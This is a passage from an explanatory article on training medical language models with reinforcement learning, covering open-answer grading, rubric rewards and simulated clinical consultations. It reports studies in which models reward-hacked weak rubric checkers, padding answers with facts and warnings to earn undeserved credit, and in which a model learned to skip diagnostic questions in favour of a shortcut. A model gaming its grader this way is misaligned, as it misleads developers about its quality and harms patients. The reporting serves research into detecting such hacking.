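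One printed case suggests that the model's answers were still vague after training. A 96-year-old woman had a Kaposi sarcoma on her eyelid. The trained model listed ten diagnoses, but Kaposi sarcoma wasn't among them. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and don't metastasise. The model's request for molecular tests, "e.g., FISH, PCR, etc.", didn't specify what to look for. The results were positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model then named the right disease. A language model given the true diagnosis had written those results, so they more or less gave the answer away.

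The choice of judge also affects the scores. On the 110 English cases, GPT-5 marked 28.2% of the trained model's final diagnoses correct and Qwen2.5-Max marked 41.8%. A human expert also graded 50 cases and agreed reasonably well with the judges, with an overall kappa of 0.65 for final diagnoses and 0.72 for first lists.

### Grading with a rubric

For answers longer than a drug name or diagnosis, such as advice to a patient, developers can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the pregnant woman might give five points for recommending nitrofurantoin, three for ordering a urine culture and two for telling her to return if she develops a fever. A language model grades the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available.

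Grading with a rubric can go wrong in two ways, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. First, the checker may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. To detect this, they had a panel of three stronger models grade the same answers with the same rubric. Second, the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect checker would reward a bad answer. To detect this, they had the stronger models compare answers with and without the rubric.

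They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the checker had newly begun to credit was rejected by the whole panel. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker checker and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. These estimates are conservative because they count a criterion as rejected only when all three panel members reject it.

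Testing the checkers before training would not have revealed the size of the problem. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. The later percentages count only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable, but by the end of training most of the model's new credits were undeserved.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end of training.

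The most common error in both medicine and science was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, an answer that recommends nitrofurantoin but omits the culture might get credit for "recommends nitrofurantoin and a urine culture". The strong checker made about one-seventh as many errors, with similar proportions of each kind.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They have the model generate answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak checker, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

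A better checker did not fix the rubric. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong checker on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the changes they reported on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
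| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

In a sample of rubrics for 500 prompts, criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for being accurate or leaving something out carried 8.6%. A model can therefore raise its reward by adding facts and warnings, with little penalty if some are false or irrelevant.

The judges in this study are also models, and they may score long answers lower than patients or doctors would. Differences in taste are less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness. Each result comes from a single training run, although two larger Qwen models showed the same growth in undeserved credits with the weak checker.

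### Rewarding the steps of a consultation

Even without options, an exam question still supplies the findings that a clinician would have to collect.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* tests whether training can teach a model to collect clinical findings itself. It uses three simulated tasks: renewing a prescription, investigating chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting an anticoagulant dose. The model sees an incomplete case, asks about one finding at a time, and then chooses from three to five actions. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question. For example, an action worth 0.90 after three questions gives a reward of 0.81. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

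They compared this reward with one that also pays for informative questions. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, and the answer to a question makes one of them 90% likely. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With a weight of 0.2, the question earns about 0.07, more than its cost of 0.03. The extra payment applied only during training. For the pain task, the results on 60 new cases were:

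| Training of MedGemma-4B | Average value | Value in high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Final action only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

Rewarding only the final action raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse in emergencies. It had learned something like a multiple-choice shortcut, choosing an action that suits most patients without finding out which kind of patient it was treating. Giving credit for questions helped, but the model still asked far fewer than the best strategy, which averages 3.9 questions.

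The emergency figures come from two patients, so they illustrate the risk but can't show how large it is. The 35 moderate-risk cases are better evidence. Averaged over three training runs, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward in 38% of these cases with the final-action reward and 67% with credit for questions.

The right amount of credit depends on the task. In the anticoagulant task, where the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions, a weight of 0.03 led to 1.2 questions, 0.1 to 2.7 and 0.2 to 4.1, but none of these weights clearly improved the average value of the decisions. In the prescription task, a model that had first learned careful questioning from examples ended up doing worse in high-risk cases than the untrained model, under either reward.

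Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how useful a question is, because a finding can reduce uncertainty without changing the treatment. A program can calculate entropy exactly in the simulator, but with real patients nobody knows the true probabilities, and the answers may be vague or wrong. The researchers also set the value of each action by hand, without asking clinical experts to validate it, and tested only one small model.

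### Is it worth giving up exact grading?

Comparing two letters takes almost no computation and always gives the same result. But in the diagnostic study, the checker occupied four of the eight graphics processors for the whole 40-hour run. A smaller checker cut the computing resources needed for judging by nearly half but made serious errors.

However, open answers make blind guesses much less likely to earn the reward. A model that guesses at random is rewarded on a quarter of four-option questions. For open answers to reward guessing as often, the checker would have to accept a quarter of all wrong answers, and a decent checker should accept far fewer when answers are short. If all errors were random, open answers would be the better choice for most questions that can be converted.

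Checker errors often aren't random. A lucky guess on one multiple-choice question doesn't help a model with the next, but a vague diagnosis that the checker wrongly accepts may be accepted in hundreds of other cases. Multiple-choice questions also have faults a model can learn to exploit, such as weak distractors, but a developer can look for those before training starts. Some of a checker's faults appear only once a model has begun to exploit them, so developers have to keep reading the outputs during training or regrade samples with a different, stronger checker.

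Open answers therefore seem most useful when the correct answer is a single drug, organism or diagnosis with few synonyms and no defensible alternatives. Removing the options would help less when a question asks which of four acceptable treatments is best, because the answer would be harder to guess but also harder to grade.
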